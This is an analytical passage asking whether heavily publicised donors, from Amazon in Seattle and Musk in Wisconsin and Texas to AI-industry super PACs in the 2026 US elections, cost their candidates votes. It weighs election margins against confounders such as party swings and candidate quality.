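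Just over $1 million of the money arrived in mid-October, about three weeks before election day. Local reporters reported it almost at once, as voters were about to receive their ballots by post. Kshama Sawant, a socialist councillor whom the chamber wanted to unseat, told voters that Amazon was trying to buy the council. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, who were both running for president, also condemned the spending, which made the city election national news.

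The chamber's candidates won only two of the seven seats. On election night Sawant was about eight points behind her opponent, Egan Orion, but she won by about four once officials had counted the later ballots.

That late swing is weak evidence of a backlash. People who voted later had more time to hear about Amazon, but late ballots in Seattle usually favour the left, and they had also carried Sawant past her opponent in 2013. The August primary, which took place before Amazon's largest contribution, gives slightly better evidence. Almost two-thirds of primary voters chose one of Sawant's rivals, so by November she must have won over some of them or attracted people who hadn't voted in August. Either could have been a reaction to Amazon, but the primary had several candidates and a lower turnout, and incumbents often do better once voters have only one alternative.

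Seattle is also a very liberal city, and labor unions spent heavily on the other side. Two of the seven candidates supported by Amazon's money won, so any donor penalty was too small to decide every race. Voters' mood may have mattered more. Two years later, without a comparable controversy over Amazon, Seattle elected the more business-friendly of two candidates for mayor.

Amazon's $1.5 million in election spending may also have led to a higher tax. In 2020 the new council, which was less friendly to Amazon than the old one, passed a payroll tax on large employers that was designed to raise several times as much as the one the previous council had repealed. The pandemic had damaged the city's finances by then, so the council had other reasons to look for money.

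### Sam Bankman-Fried in Oregon, 2022

Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had researched AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran in the May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him, an unusually large sum for a House primary.

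Voters could hardly miss the advertisements, and reporters soon explained who had funded them. Coverage grew when House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to the party's House leaders, spent about $1 million more on Flynn. Several of his rivals protested together and presented him to voters as a crypto billionaire's candidate.

Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator backed by unions and Hispanic members of Congress, by about 37% of the vote to 18%. The super PAC had spent more than $700 for each vote he received.

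Yet Flynn came second out of nine candidates, ahead of another state legislator and a former county commissioner. Unknown first-time candidates rarely do that well. The money probably gained him far more votes than it lost him, even if much of it was wasted and some voters disliked its source.

The super PAC's other primaries are also evidence against a general backlash to Bankman-Fried. It backed several Democrats who won that year, including Lucy McBath in Georgia and Jasmine Crockett in Texas. Both already held elected office and had supporters of their own, and the super PAC spent much less on each of them than on Flynn. Perhaps voters object to a donor mainly when the candidate seems to have little other support. Or Flynn may have lost because he was inexperienced, which $10 million in spending couldn't overcome.

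When Oregonians voted in the primary, Bankman-Fried was a little-known billionaire with a good reputation. His company collapsed six months later, in November, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, so the primary result is not evidence of how voters treat a disgraced donor.

### Elon Musk in Wisconsin, 2025

On April 1, 2025, Wisconsin voters chose between Susan Crawford, a liberal judge, and Brad Schimel, a conservative one, for a seat that would decide the majority on the state's Supreme Court. Elon Musk and groups tied to him spent about $25 million supporting Schimel, in a race that cost about $100 million.

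Musk made no attempt to hide his involvement, and his payments and the legal fight over them brought more coverage at every step. His super PAC offered voters money to sign a petition against "activist judges", and two days before the election he handed out two $1 million cheques in Green Bay. The state's attorney general, a Democrat, sued to stop the payments, but according to Fortune (2025) the state Supreme Court unanimously declined to rule on the case because of a technicality.

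Wisconsin Democrats built much of their campaign around Musk, under the slogan "People v. Musk". They could also point to a possible conflict of interest, because Tesla was suing the state over a law barring it from opening its own dealerships, and the case might reach the court. Crawford won by 10 points. Moynihan argued in *The Biggest Loser in Wisconsin* that Musk's image was so negative that it might outweigh the money and social media support he brought to a candidate.

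The same ballot included an election for state superintendent, who runs Wisconsin's education department. Democrats supported the incumbent, Jill Underly, and Republicans supported Brittany Kinser, a charter school supporter. Musk didn't focus on that race, so comparing Schimel with Kinser seems to isolate his effect. The 2023 Supreme Court election, held before Musk was involved in Wisconsin politics, provides a second comparison. The vote totals are rounded.

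| Race | Votes for the Democratic-backed candidate | Votes for the Republican-backed candidate | Democratic-backed candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2023 | 1.02 million | 0.82 million | 11 points |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | 1.30 million | 1.06 million | 10 points |
| Superintendent, 2025 | 1.15 million | 1.02 million | 6 points |

Schimel lost by about four points more than Kinser. If the two races had been identical except for Musk, those four points would be the net effect of his involvement. The donor penalty would have been larger, because Musk's advertisements and canvassers presumably won Schimel some votes. If they had gained him two points, for example, the penalty would have been six.

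But the races differed in other ways. Trump had endorsed Schimel and not Kinser, so some voters may have been reacting to the president. The court was likely to rule on abortion, union rights and electoral districts, which mattered more to many Democrats than who ran the education department. Crawford had tens of millions of dollars behind her, some from Democratic billionaires, while the superintendent race cost far less. Underly was also a weak candidate. The Democratic governor, Tony Evers, declined to endorse her after she changed the standards for pupils' test scores. A stronger incumbent might have beaten Kinser by as much as Crawford beat Schimel.

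The vote totals raise another doubt. Schimel received about 40,000 more votes than Kinser but lost by a wider margin. About 200,000 people voted for a judge and left the superintendent race blank, which could explain the whole difference in margin. If all of Kinser's supporters voted for Schimel and all of Underly's for Crawford, nearly 80% of those extra voters must have chosen Crawford. Schimel could then have lost by more than Kinser without any Republicans switching sides. Some people must have split their votes, but the totals don't show how many.

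This comparison also misses one of the most likely forms of backlash, which is higher Democratic turnout. A Democrat who voted only because of Musk could vote against both Schimel and Kinser, so both would lose support and the gap between them wouldn't change. For the same reason, the comparison misses most of the benefit if Musk brought out Republicans.

Some Republicans thought Musk brought out conservative voters, and the totals make that plausible. Schimel got about 240,000 more votes than the conservative candidate had in 2023, and his total would have won that election. But Crawford got about 280,000 more than the liberal candidate had. Musk may have mobilised both sides, in which case his supporters and opponents largely cancelled each other out. Trump's return to office probably accounts for some of the increase too.

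Schimel did about a point better than the conservative candidate in 2023. Fortune reported that Republicans had been pessimistic about the seat before Musk arrived, partly because Democrats were so good at getting their educated supporters to vote in obscure elections. The comparison with 2023 suggests that Musk made little difference, while the other comparison suggests that he lowered Schimel's result by four points. Neither suggests that Schimel would have won without him.

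### Elon Musk in Texas, 2026

After Wisconsin, Musk promised to do "a lot less" political spending, but by October 2026 he had broken his own record. He put more than $200 million into the Texas Senate race, according to a *New York Times* analysis cited in *James Talarico wasn't born the last time a Democrat won a Texas Senate race* (Gioino, 2026). He backed Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, against James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator who was training to be a Presbyterian minister.

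Musk's money was at first harder to see than it had been in Wisconsin. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) traced it in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*. On September 9, Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. The next day, the fund put $75 million into a new committee called Texas PAC, which soon ran television ads praising Paxton and attacking Talarico. Two weeks later, Musk gave another $83 million, and the fund passed on the same amount within a day.

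The advertisements named only Texas PAC. Musk's part in funding them became public when the Senate Leadership Fund reported its donors on October 15, about a month after the advertisements began and just before early voting. He was far less conspicuous than he had been in Wisconsin. That week, *Elon Musk goes big on 2026 elections, but not from center stage* (Lim, 2026) and ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) drew attention to how quietly he was spending.

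According to Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, Talarico's campaign hadn't planned to run against Musk, whom many Texans admired as an entrepreneur. But once the money arrived, the campaign made his spending a theme. Talarico told voters that the Senate seat didn't belong to Musk, and that Musk wanted Texas's land, water and tax dollars. He also accused Musk of trying to buy a state park, though he offered no evidence of a deal trading political support for public land. Talarico's message was meant to make voters ask what the donor expected in return, as the voters in Coate's model do.

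Talarico won by 55.1% to 43% (Radcliffe, *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton*, 2026). No Democrat had won a Senate seat in Texas since 1988, and Trump had carried the state by 13.7 points two years earlier. The next day, Talarico described his victory as a message to Musk that Texas was not for sale (CBS News, *Talarico says his Texas Senate win sends message to Elon Musk*, 2026).

But other Texas Republicans lost too. Murray (2026), in *Letter from Texas*, a review of the results by a University of Houston political scientist, reports that Democrats won all six major state executive offices on the ballot, by five to seven points, as well as ten statewide judicial races. Klibanoff (2026), in *How Texas Democrats pulled off their historic election upset*, reports that half of voters had known nothing about the Democrats' statewide candidates, so few people can have chosen them for their attacks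 on a donor.

Compared with Trump's 2024 result, the margin moved about 26 points towards the Democrats in Paxton's Senate race and 19 to 21 points in the executive races, so Paxton did about five to seven points worse than other Republicans on the same ballot. Races where Musk had spent far less moved at least 70% as much as Paxton's.

Even the remaining gap is hard to blame on Musk, because Paxton had serious problems. The Texas House had impeached him in 2023 over allegations of bribery and corruption, although the state Senate acquitted him. Paxton refused to debate Talarico. John Cornyn, the Republican senator he had beaten in the primary, called him lazy and wouldn't raise money for him. Talarico was also the best fundraiser among candidates in the country. By early September, before Musk's large gifts, he had raised $72 million to Paxton's $16.8 million, so a backlash against Musk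 can't explain Talarico's financial lead.

The Senate Leadership Fund, which supported Cornyn in the Republican primary, had estimated that defending the seat with Paxton as the nominee would cost $150 million to $200 million. Musk spent so much in Texas partly because Paxton was already in trouble. Someone who noticed only that the candidate with the most money behind him lost badly could easily mistake the spending for the cause of the loss.

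The comparison with the other Republicans could understate the backlash. Musk was also the largest donor to Governor Greg Abbott, giving $5.5 million, and Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who beat Abbott, attacked him over it. If anger at Musk hurt the whole Republican ticket, the executive races don't show how Republicans would have done without him. But his canvassers may also have brought out Republicans who voted for every candidate on the ticket.

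Republicans gave other explanations for the defeat. *Texas Republicans point fingers after Democratic midterm sweep* (Birenbaum and Mahajan, 2026) reports that they blamed Trump, Paxton and each other. Senator Ted Cruz said the party had lost blue-collar voters, farmers and ranchers, young people and Hispanics, and that fewer evangelicals had voted. Murray emphasises Trump's unpopularity and the war with Iran. Democrats gained nine Senate seats nationally, including one in South Carolina, so Texas was part of a much larger Republican defeat.

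Musk told an interviewer that he felt "pretty foolish" about the money, according to *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026). But he added that the result might have been much worse without it, and nobody has shown that he's wrong.

### Musk's support for Trump in 2024

Musk was at least as visible in 2024, and his candidate won. He spent over $291 million on Trump and other Republicans, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). He appeared on stage with Trump in Pennsylvania and gave away $1 million a day to registered voters in swing states who had signed his petition. Philadelphia's district attorney sued to stop the giveaway, and a judge allowed it to continue.

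In 2024, Democrats tried to use Elon Musk's support for Donald Trump against Trump. They mocked Musk at rallies and warned that a billionaire was buying influence over a government that regulated his companies and gave them contracts. Trump still won all seven swing states and beat Kamala Harris by about 1.5 points nationally.

Musk's group concentrated on the swing states, so his effect might be expected to show most clearly there. Between 2020 and 2024, the national margin moved about six points towards Trump, while the swing states moved by an average of about 3.5 points and Wisconsin by only 1.5. Harris's campaign also concentrated on those states and had more money than Trump's, which is a simpler explanation for the smaller shift than Musk putting voters off.

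The method used to compare Schimel and Kinser gives the opposite result when applied to Trump and Eric Hovde, the Republican candidate for the Senate, in Wisconsin. Trump won the state by a little under a point and Hovde lost by a little under a point, so Trump, whom Musk had supported much more prominently, did almost two points better. Few people would conclude that Musk's support gained Trump two points, since the two candidates differed in so many other ways. The comparison between Schimel and Kinser is doubtful for the same reason.

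Inflation and President Biden's unpopularity made 2024 a good year for Republicans, and Trump might have won without Elon Musk's support. Still, the election shows that a candidate can win with a very famous and controversial donor. Voters may have disliked Musk less before he led the Department of Government Efficiency, so how much a donor hurts a candidate may change quickly.

### The Democratic campaign against the Koch brothers, 2014

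Charles and David Koch, who controlled Koch Industries, led a network of conservative donors that reportedly planned to spend nearly $300 million in the two years before the 2014 elections. One of the network's main groups was Americans for Prosperity, a nonprofit that didn't name its donors.

Voters heard about the Koch brothers mainly from Democrats. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the Senate, repeatedly attacked the brothers in speeches and called them un-American. Democratic candidates named them in advertisements, and the party's Senate campaign committee told supporters that Republicans were "addicted to Koch". It was probably the most sustained attempt a US party had made to make a donor an election issue.

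Democrats lost nine Senate seats and their majority. Polls early in the campaign had found that about half of voters had never heard of the Kochs, so Democrats had to explain who they were before campaigning against them. They evidently had little success, since most of YouGov's respondents still had no opinion of Charles Koch twelve years later.

The results in Michigan and Alaska show how hard it is to judge even a failed campaign. In Michigan, a Koch company had stored large piles of dusty oil waste beside the Detroit River. The Democratic candidate, Gary Peters, had taken up residents' complaints, and he won by 13 points. In Alaska, Democrats attacked the Koch brothers because one of their companies was closing a refinery near Fairbanks, and Senator Mark Begich lost by two points. Despite losing, Begich arguably did the more impressive job, because Barack Obama had won Michigan by nine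 points in 2012 and lost Alaska by 14. But Begich, unlike Peters, was an incumbent.

Most of the contested seats were in states that usually voted Republican, and Obama was unpopular. Democrats might have lost even more without the attacks on the Kochs, just as Republicans might have lost more without Musk in 2026. The attacks seem to have mobilised the Democrats' own donors without costing Republicans many votes. The Democrats' Senate committee used the Kochs constantly in its fundraising appeals, and it raised more than its Republican counterpart.

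### Why famous defeats exaggerate the effect

People usually assume that money wins, as in the headline *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). A billionaire's defeat therefore makes a better story than a donor quietly helping a candidate win by three points. Lists of famous backfires rarely mention the billionaires who supported winners, for example, or the cryptocurrency industry's expensive and successful campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million supporting Talarico, according to Mesa. If Talarico had lost, that spending might also have become a story about backlash.

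Looking only at defeats can make a donor's support seem harmful when it helped. Suppose 100 candidates each have a billionaire's support, and opponents make an issue of it every time. The support gains each candidate two points on balance, which raises the number of winners from 40 to 50. Someone who collects the 50 defeats will have 50 true stories in which a billionaire became the issue and the candidate lost, even though the support hurt none of the candidates.

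Musk's record in the 2026 midterms looks very different depending on whether one counts candidates or dollars. Of the 106 candidates he backed, 44 lost, according to a BBC count that Porter cites. That is a respectable record in a terrible year for Republicans. But *Wired* reported that more than 99 cents of every traceable dollar he put into decided races went to races his candidates lost, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk's Money On Fire* (2026). Both figures can be true because he spent most of the money on a few difficult races, above all in Texas. The total he gave is also uncertain. Bloomberg put it at $486 million, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and CNBC at $515 million.

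Neither figure measures Musk's effect. The count of candidates probably includes many who were never in danger of losing, and the count of dollars gives most weight to those who needed help. Party also affected the results. Lake reported that by July billionaires had put $433 million into the midterms, 80% of it for Republicans. When Republicans lost across the country, billionaires' candidates were bound to lose too, whatever voters thought of billionaires.

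A fairer test would choose the elections before anyone knew the results. A researcher could take every race in which one donor supplied more than a tenth of the money, record which donors became an issue, and compare each candidate with others from the same party in similar places. Donors' decisions to spend more on struggling candidates would still distort the comparison, but the sample would include donor-backed candidates who won.

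### What the apparent backfires share

Visibility alone doesn't separate the defeats from the victories. The conditions each side faced do so much better:

| Election | How visible the donor was | Whom other conditions favoured | How the donor's side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2019 | High | The left, in most districts | Won two seats of seven |
| Oregon, 2022 | Fairly high | Salinas, who had experience and local allies | Lost |
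| Wisconsin, 2025 | Very high | Democrats, who had won the last such race easily | Lost |
| Texas, 2026 | High in the last weeks | Democrats, in a national landslide | Lost |
| President, 2024 | Very high | Republicans | Won |
| Senate, 2014 | Low, despite the Democrats' efforts | Republicans | Won |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easier to judge whom conditions favoured once the result is known. Still, all four defeats can be explained without a donor penalty. There may well have been a penalty in each race, but it probably wasn't large enough to change the result. Sawant's race comes closest to being an exception, since a shift of little more than two points of the vote would have reversed the outcome.

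In all four defeats, one person or company also supplied so much of the money that opponents could reduce a complicated subject to a single name. In three, opponents could say what the donor might want. Amazon had fought a tax, Tesla was suing Wisconsin, and Musk had business interests in Texas. The fourth donor, Bankman-Fried, said he cared about preventing pandemics, but voters who knew he owned a cryptocurrency exchange could easily suspect another motive.

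Whether a donor is an outsider seems to matter less than one would expect from the stories. Musk was an outsider in Wisconsin, and Bankman-Fried lived in the Bahamas, but Amazon was Seattle's best-known company and Musk lives in Texas.

Opponents also had the means to tell people about the donor. Crawford and Talarico were among the best-funded candidates ever to run for their offices, and Sawant had national politicians repeating her message. This may be the hardest condition for most candidates to meet, because a challenger with little money can be unable to afford advertisements about an opponent's donor, even when that donor would be an ideal target.

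## AI-industry money in the 2026 US elections

The AI industry played little part in earlier US elections. In 2026 its super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted more than twice as much, $170.5 million, for the cryptocurrency industry. Elon Musk put far more than $79 million into the Texas Senate race alone.

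Most candidates with AI-industry support won their primaries, but several of those in close races lost in November. Critics of the industry quickly called the losses a backlash, though these candidates might have lost just as badly without the industry's money. Most were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and some had defended data centres that many voters opposed.

### Two networks with different aims

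Leading the Future, the larger of the two main networks, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. According to *Leading the Future*, a profile in Molly White's Citation Needed tracker of technology companies' election spending, the network copied its structure from the crypto industry's Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

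Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and is more willing to let states write their own rules. It has one super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, but stipulated that the money couldn't go to elections. Anthropic's employees gave the super PACs about $3.2 million more, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. Leading the Future's donors have an equally obvious interest in lighter rules.

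The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that both support some regulation and want to protect children online. Leading the Future supports New York's main AI safety law in its final form. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, accepts that a thorough federal law could replace state laws. Voters would have to follow the subject closely to know which network they oppose.

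Public First's donors are also harder to identify than Leading the Future's. Leading the Future's biggest donors appear by name in federal filings, although its nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors. Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and about three-quarters of that came from Public First Action, which keeps its donors private. Carson told CNBC that the group's donors included people who worked for OpenAI, Google and X.

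Few voters would have looked up either network. White wrote in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that most people didn't know about the spending. They would have learned little about it from the networks' advertisements. For instance, the Texas Tribune (2026) described one for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, that didn't mention AI. To connect it to AI, someone who saw it would have had to notice the name American Mission, look it up, and then work out what Andreessen and Brockman wanted from Congress.

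### A nearly perfect record in the primaries

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. Two hadn't faced voters yet, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost one.

Primaries are where a donor penalty should be easiest to see, and nearly all of these candidates won anyway. But a record like this is poor evidence that the money helped, since a donor can get one just by supporting people who are already winning. If s is the share of a donor's candidates who are favourites, p the share of favourites who win, and q the share of the other candidates who win, then

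success rate = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Fairshake's high success rate came mostly from backing favourites. Its spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the favourites, who won all 74 of their races, from the competitive races, where Fairshake's side won 10 of 18. Together, these results give a success rate of 91%. If Fairshake had chosen sides in the competitive races by coin toss, its expected overall rate would have been 90%.

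Leading the Future also supported many candidates who were likely to win. It spent about $1 million each on Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle, sitting Democratic congressmen from New York. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that it spent $1.1 million on Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who won Republican primaries in two Georgia districts that were sure to elect Republicans in November.

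Even in a district that always elects Republicans, money could well decide the primary, which may be the only real contest. So the Georgia primaries may be evidence that AI money helped, but the same candidates' victories in November are not.

Leading the Future backed one winner and one loser in the Illinois primaries. Think Big spent $1.4 million on Jackson and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, both Democrats and former members of Congress trying to return to the House. According to Fortune (2026), AI and crypto spending had become a "lightning rod" in the state's primaries, yet Bean won. Jackson lost, but he had also gone to prison for misusing campaign money, which opponents could hold against him regardless of who paid for his advertisements.

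The networks look less cautious when measured by dollars rather than by number of candidates. Sledge calculated that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in races where the result was in doubt. More than two-fifths of the total, $21.3 million, went to one Manhattan race.

### Alex Bores in New York

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and votes heavily Democratic, so the Democratic primary on June 23 would almost certainly decide its representative. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He co-authored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

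Leading the Future made an example of Bores, the author of the RAISE Act. In an early advertisement, the group argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and hold back innovation. According to CNBC, the group could support the law and still oppose Bores because he had wanted a tougher version, which Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken before she signed it.

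Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to Sataua, or $13.2 million according to Citation Needed, whose tally may have missed some later filings. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million through a super PAC called You Can Push Back, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR, which receives money from Anthropic. In total, technology donors spent roughly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him.

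Micah Lasher, another member of the assembly, won. Bores came second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future had stopped Bores but hadn't gained an ally on AI regulation. Voters who wanted strict rules could have chosen either Lasher or Bores.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the attacks had backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. NPR's reporters also thought the heavy advertising had mainly made Bores better known.

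This may be partly right, but Calvin was on Bores's side of the AI debate, and Axios cited neither a poll for Bores's starting support nor an exact count for his finish. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show how much of the rise the attacks caused. Little-known candidates often start in single digits and gain support as they campaign, and Bores had eight months to campaign. He also had at least $13 million of favourable advertising from Public First, which would probably have helped him even if nobody had resented Leading the Future.

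Some of that $13 million was a response to the attacks. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, and might have spent much less on Bores if its rival had not attacked him. But this large counter-mobilisation came mostly through a network of AI insiders with its own policy aims, and ordinary New Yorkers could have been indifferent to the dispute.

Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), its organisers credited a growing backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favoured regulation. The total was less than the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised by the end of 2025, according to CNBC. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't tell how many gave because of the backlash.

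Lasher benefited from the attacks on Bores, so any donor penalty should have fallen on him, but there is little sign that it did. The advertisements attacked Bores, and Lasher's record made it hard to present him as the AI industry's candidate. This resembles the experiments in which an outside group attacked one candidate and viewers didn't blame the other. Leading the Future said little afterwards. Its co-founder, Josh Vlasto, said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework. Calvin took this as an admission that the group hadn't caused Bores's defeat, but the group may also have avoided claiming credit because doing so could have embarrassed Lasher.

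Bores said the industry was using its money to try to frighten other politicians, and called the donors "a handful of oligarchs". His rivals had an obvious reply, that AI employees and a crypto billionaire supported him, but neither NPR nor Axios reported that they used it. Perhaps Lasher found it awkward to attack donors who agreed with him about regulation. Or perhaps voters don't much mind AI money when they like what it is for. If the second explanation is right, the donor penalty for AI-industry money depends heavily on the donor's aims, and a poll about "AI money" in general won't measure the difference.

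### "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate election in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. Darline Graham, a Republican, held the seat that had belonged to her brother, Lindsey Graham, until his death. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

The *Data Center Darline* (2026) website, which promoted Andrews's campaign, quoted Graham as saying, "I just said I'm for data centers," and accused her of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for them. It attributed her position to a super PAC that had spent more than $1.1 million on her, with money from Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It also warned of higher electricity and water bills, described a dispute over a $3 billion data center in Spartanburg, and asked for donations.

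The website appealed to the suspicion described in Coate's model. Voters might not have cared if they had learned only that Graham had rich supporters in California, but the website also told them what those supporters wanted, what she had already done for them and how it might raise household bills. It also avoided the name-recognition problem Democrats had with the Koch brothers in 2014, because people who had never heard of Andreessen could still understand "data center".

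The effect of the donors is almost impossible to separate from the effect of Graham's support for data centres. She had stated that support publicly, so Andrews could have attacked her for it even if the AI industry had spent nothing, and the nickname would have worked just as well. The donors may have made the charge more believable or memorable, which could have changed a few votes, but no survey seems to have tested how many.

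Reports differ on how much the industry spent on Graham. Sataua gives $4.8 million for two super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future. Leading the Future's network set up Building the Future late in the campaign to help candidates who supported data centres. Citation Needed gives $5.2 million for the same two, probably because it includes later spending. If Building the Future spent its entire $2.5 million on Graham, American Mission spent the other $2.7 million, which would explain why some accounts give only $2.7 million.

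Most of this money arrived after the attacks had started. The website was up by late September, when it listed a total of $1.1 million. Building the Future began advertising only in mid-October. By then Graham was in an "unexpectedly tight race", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). As with Musk and Paxton in Texas, the donors spent more because their candidate was in trouble, so the spending can't have caused all of that trouble.

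Silverman and Frank (2026) note in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* that Donald Trump won South Carolina by 17.9 points in 2024, so the margin shifted about 22 points towards the Democrats. The contests for state executive offices in Texas also shifted by 19 to 21 points on the same day. If South Carolina would otherwise have moved like those races, Graham's donors, her support for data centres and her own weaknesses as a candidate together account for only one to three points of the shift.

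Texas is only a rough guide to South Carolina. Lindsey Graham had won his last election by only 10.3 points, so the seat may have been easier for Democrats than Trump's margin implies. But South Carolina also elected a governor in November, and by the next morning the state wasn't on the list of governorships that Democrats had taken from Republicans. If the Republican candidate for governor did win, Darline Graham ran behind her own party, and something about her or her campaign lost her votes. The industry's money is one possible reason, but she was also new to the Senate, owed her place largely to her surname and Trump's support, and had a well-known opponent's nickname attached to her.

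### The other close races

AI-industry money supported candidates in several other competitive races. The sums are Sataua's, rounded, except that the South Carolina figure combines two committees.

| Race | Candidate with AI support | Network | Spent on the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost by 4.4 points |
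| Montana's 1st district | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost by 5.8 points |
| Florida's 25th district | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won by 5.1 points |
| Florida's 25th district | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,000 | Lost by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,000 | Won by 6.6 points |

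Moskowitz, the Democrat, beat Singer, although Public First spent more than three times as much on Singer as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz. That is not what one would expect if voters had been punishing Leading the Future for opposing strict rules. The Democrat won every contest in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network was paying. Ricketts, the only Republican to win, ran against an independent, Dan Osborn.

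We also can't learn much from sums this small. The crypto industry spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times what Public First spent on Ricketts, so a Nebraskan who wanted to punish a candidate for his technology donors had far more reason to think about crypto. In Montana, $590,000 might have bought enough advertising to help Flint a little, or given his opponent something to criticize, but it probably doesn't explain a defeat by nearly six points.

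Both sides of the AI debate still drew conclusions from the results. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The article also reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. Leading the Future spent more on its losing race in South Carolina than Public First spent on any race it lost that night. But Singer didn't lose because voters opposed AI safeguards, and support for safeguards can't fully explain Flint's defeat.

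### A Democratic landslide

Any Republican in a close race was in danger in November. The morning after the election, Friedman (2026) reported in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that NBC expected Democrats to win at least 258 House seats, which would be their most since 1993. Democrats had also taken Senate seats in states as Republican as Kansas.

Crypto is a useful comparison because its super PACs spent much more than the AI industry's and had no particular connection with data centres, yet fared no better. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races in the general election. All three losing candidates were Republicans, and Ricketts won the fourth race. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, described the night as a sweeping victory for Democrats and an enormous loss for the crypto industry. The industry's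 loss may simply reflect the Democrats' victory, since crypto super PACs had spent $125.5 million helping Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the two industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. After the primaries, White had wondered whether early defeats pointed to a backlash against technology money or just to strong opponents, and she thought November gave "a clearer answer". That seems doubtful, because party mattered most in November, which probably made it the worst time to look for an effect of donors.

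When Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. Although the industry was at least as visible the second time, Brown's win is weak evidence of a backlash, because he had a different opponent and the country had moved from a good Republican year to a dreadful one. Fairshake's claim about the 2024 result was no better supported.

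Primaries remove party as a confounding factor, and White's figures for them look quite different. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it (64%) went to the winning side. Their failures included $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois. But if the money regularly repelled voters, it shouldn't have ended up on the winning side almost two-thirds of the time, unless the super PACs were very good at picking winners, which they may have been because that was part of their strategy.

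AI-industry money has an even better record in primaries, with one loss among Leading the Future's first 26 decided races. Much of that record comes from backing safe candidates, but that doesn't explain why so few opponents made the money a serious problem for them. This is probably partly because they couldn't afford to. A challenger to Morelle would have needed to tell voters about Think Big, its connection to Leading the Future and its donors' plans for AI law, while also introducing themselves.

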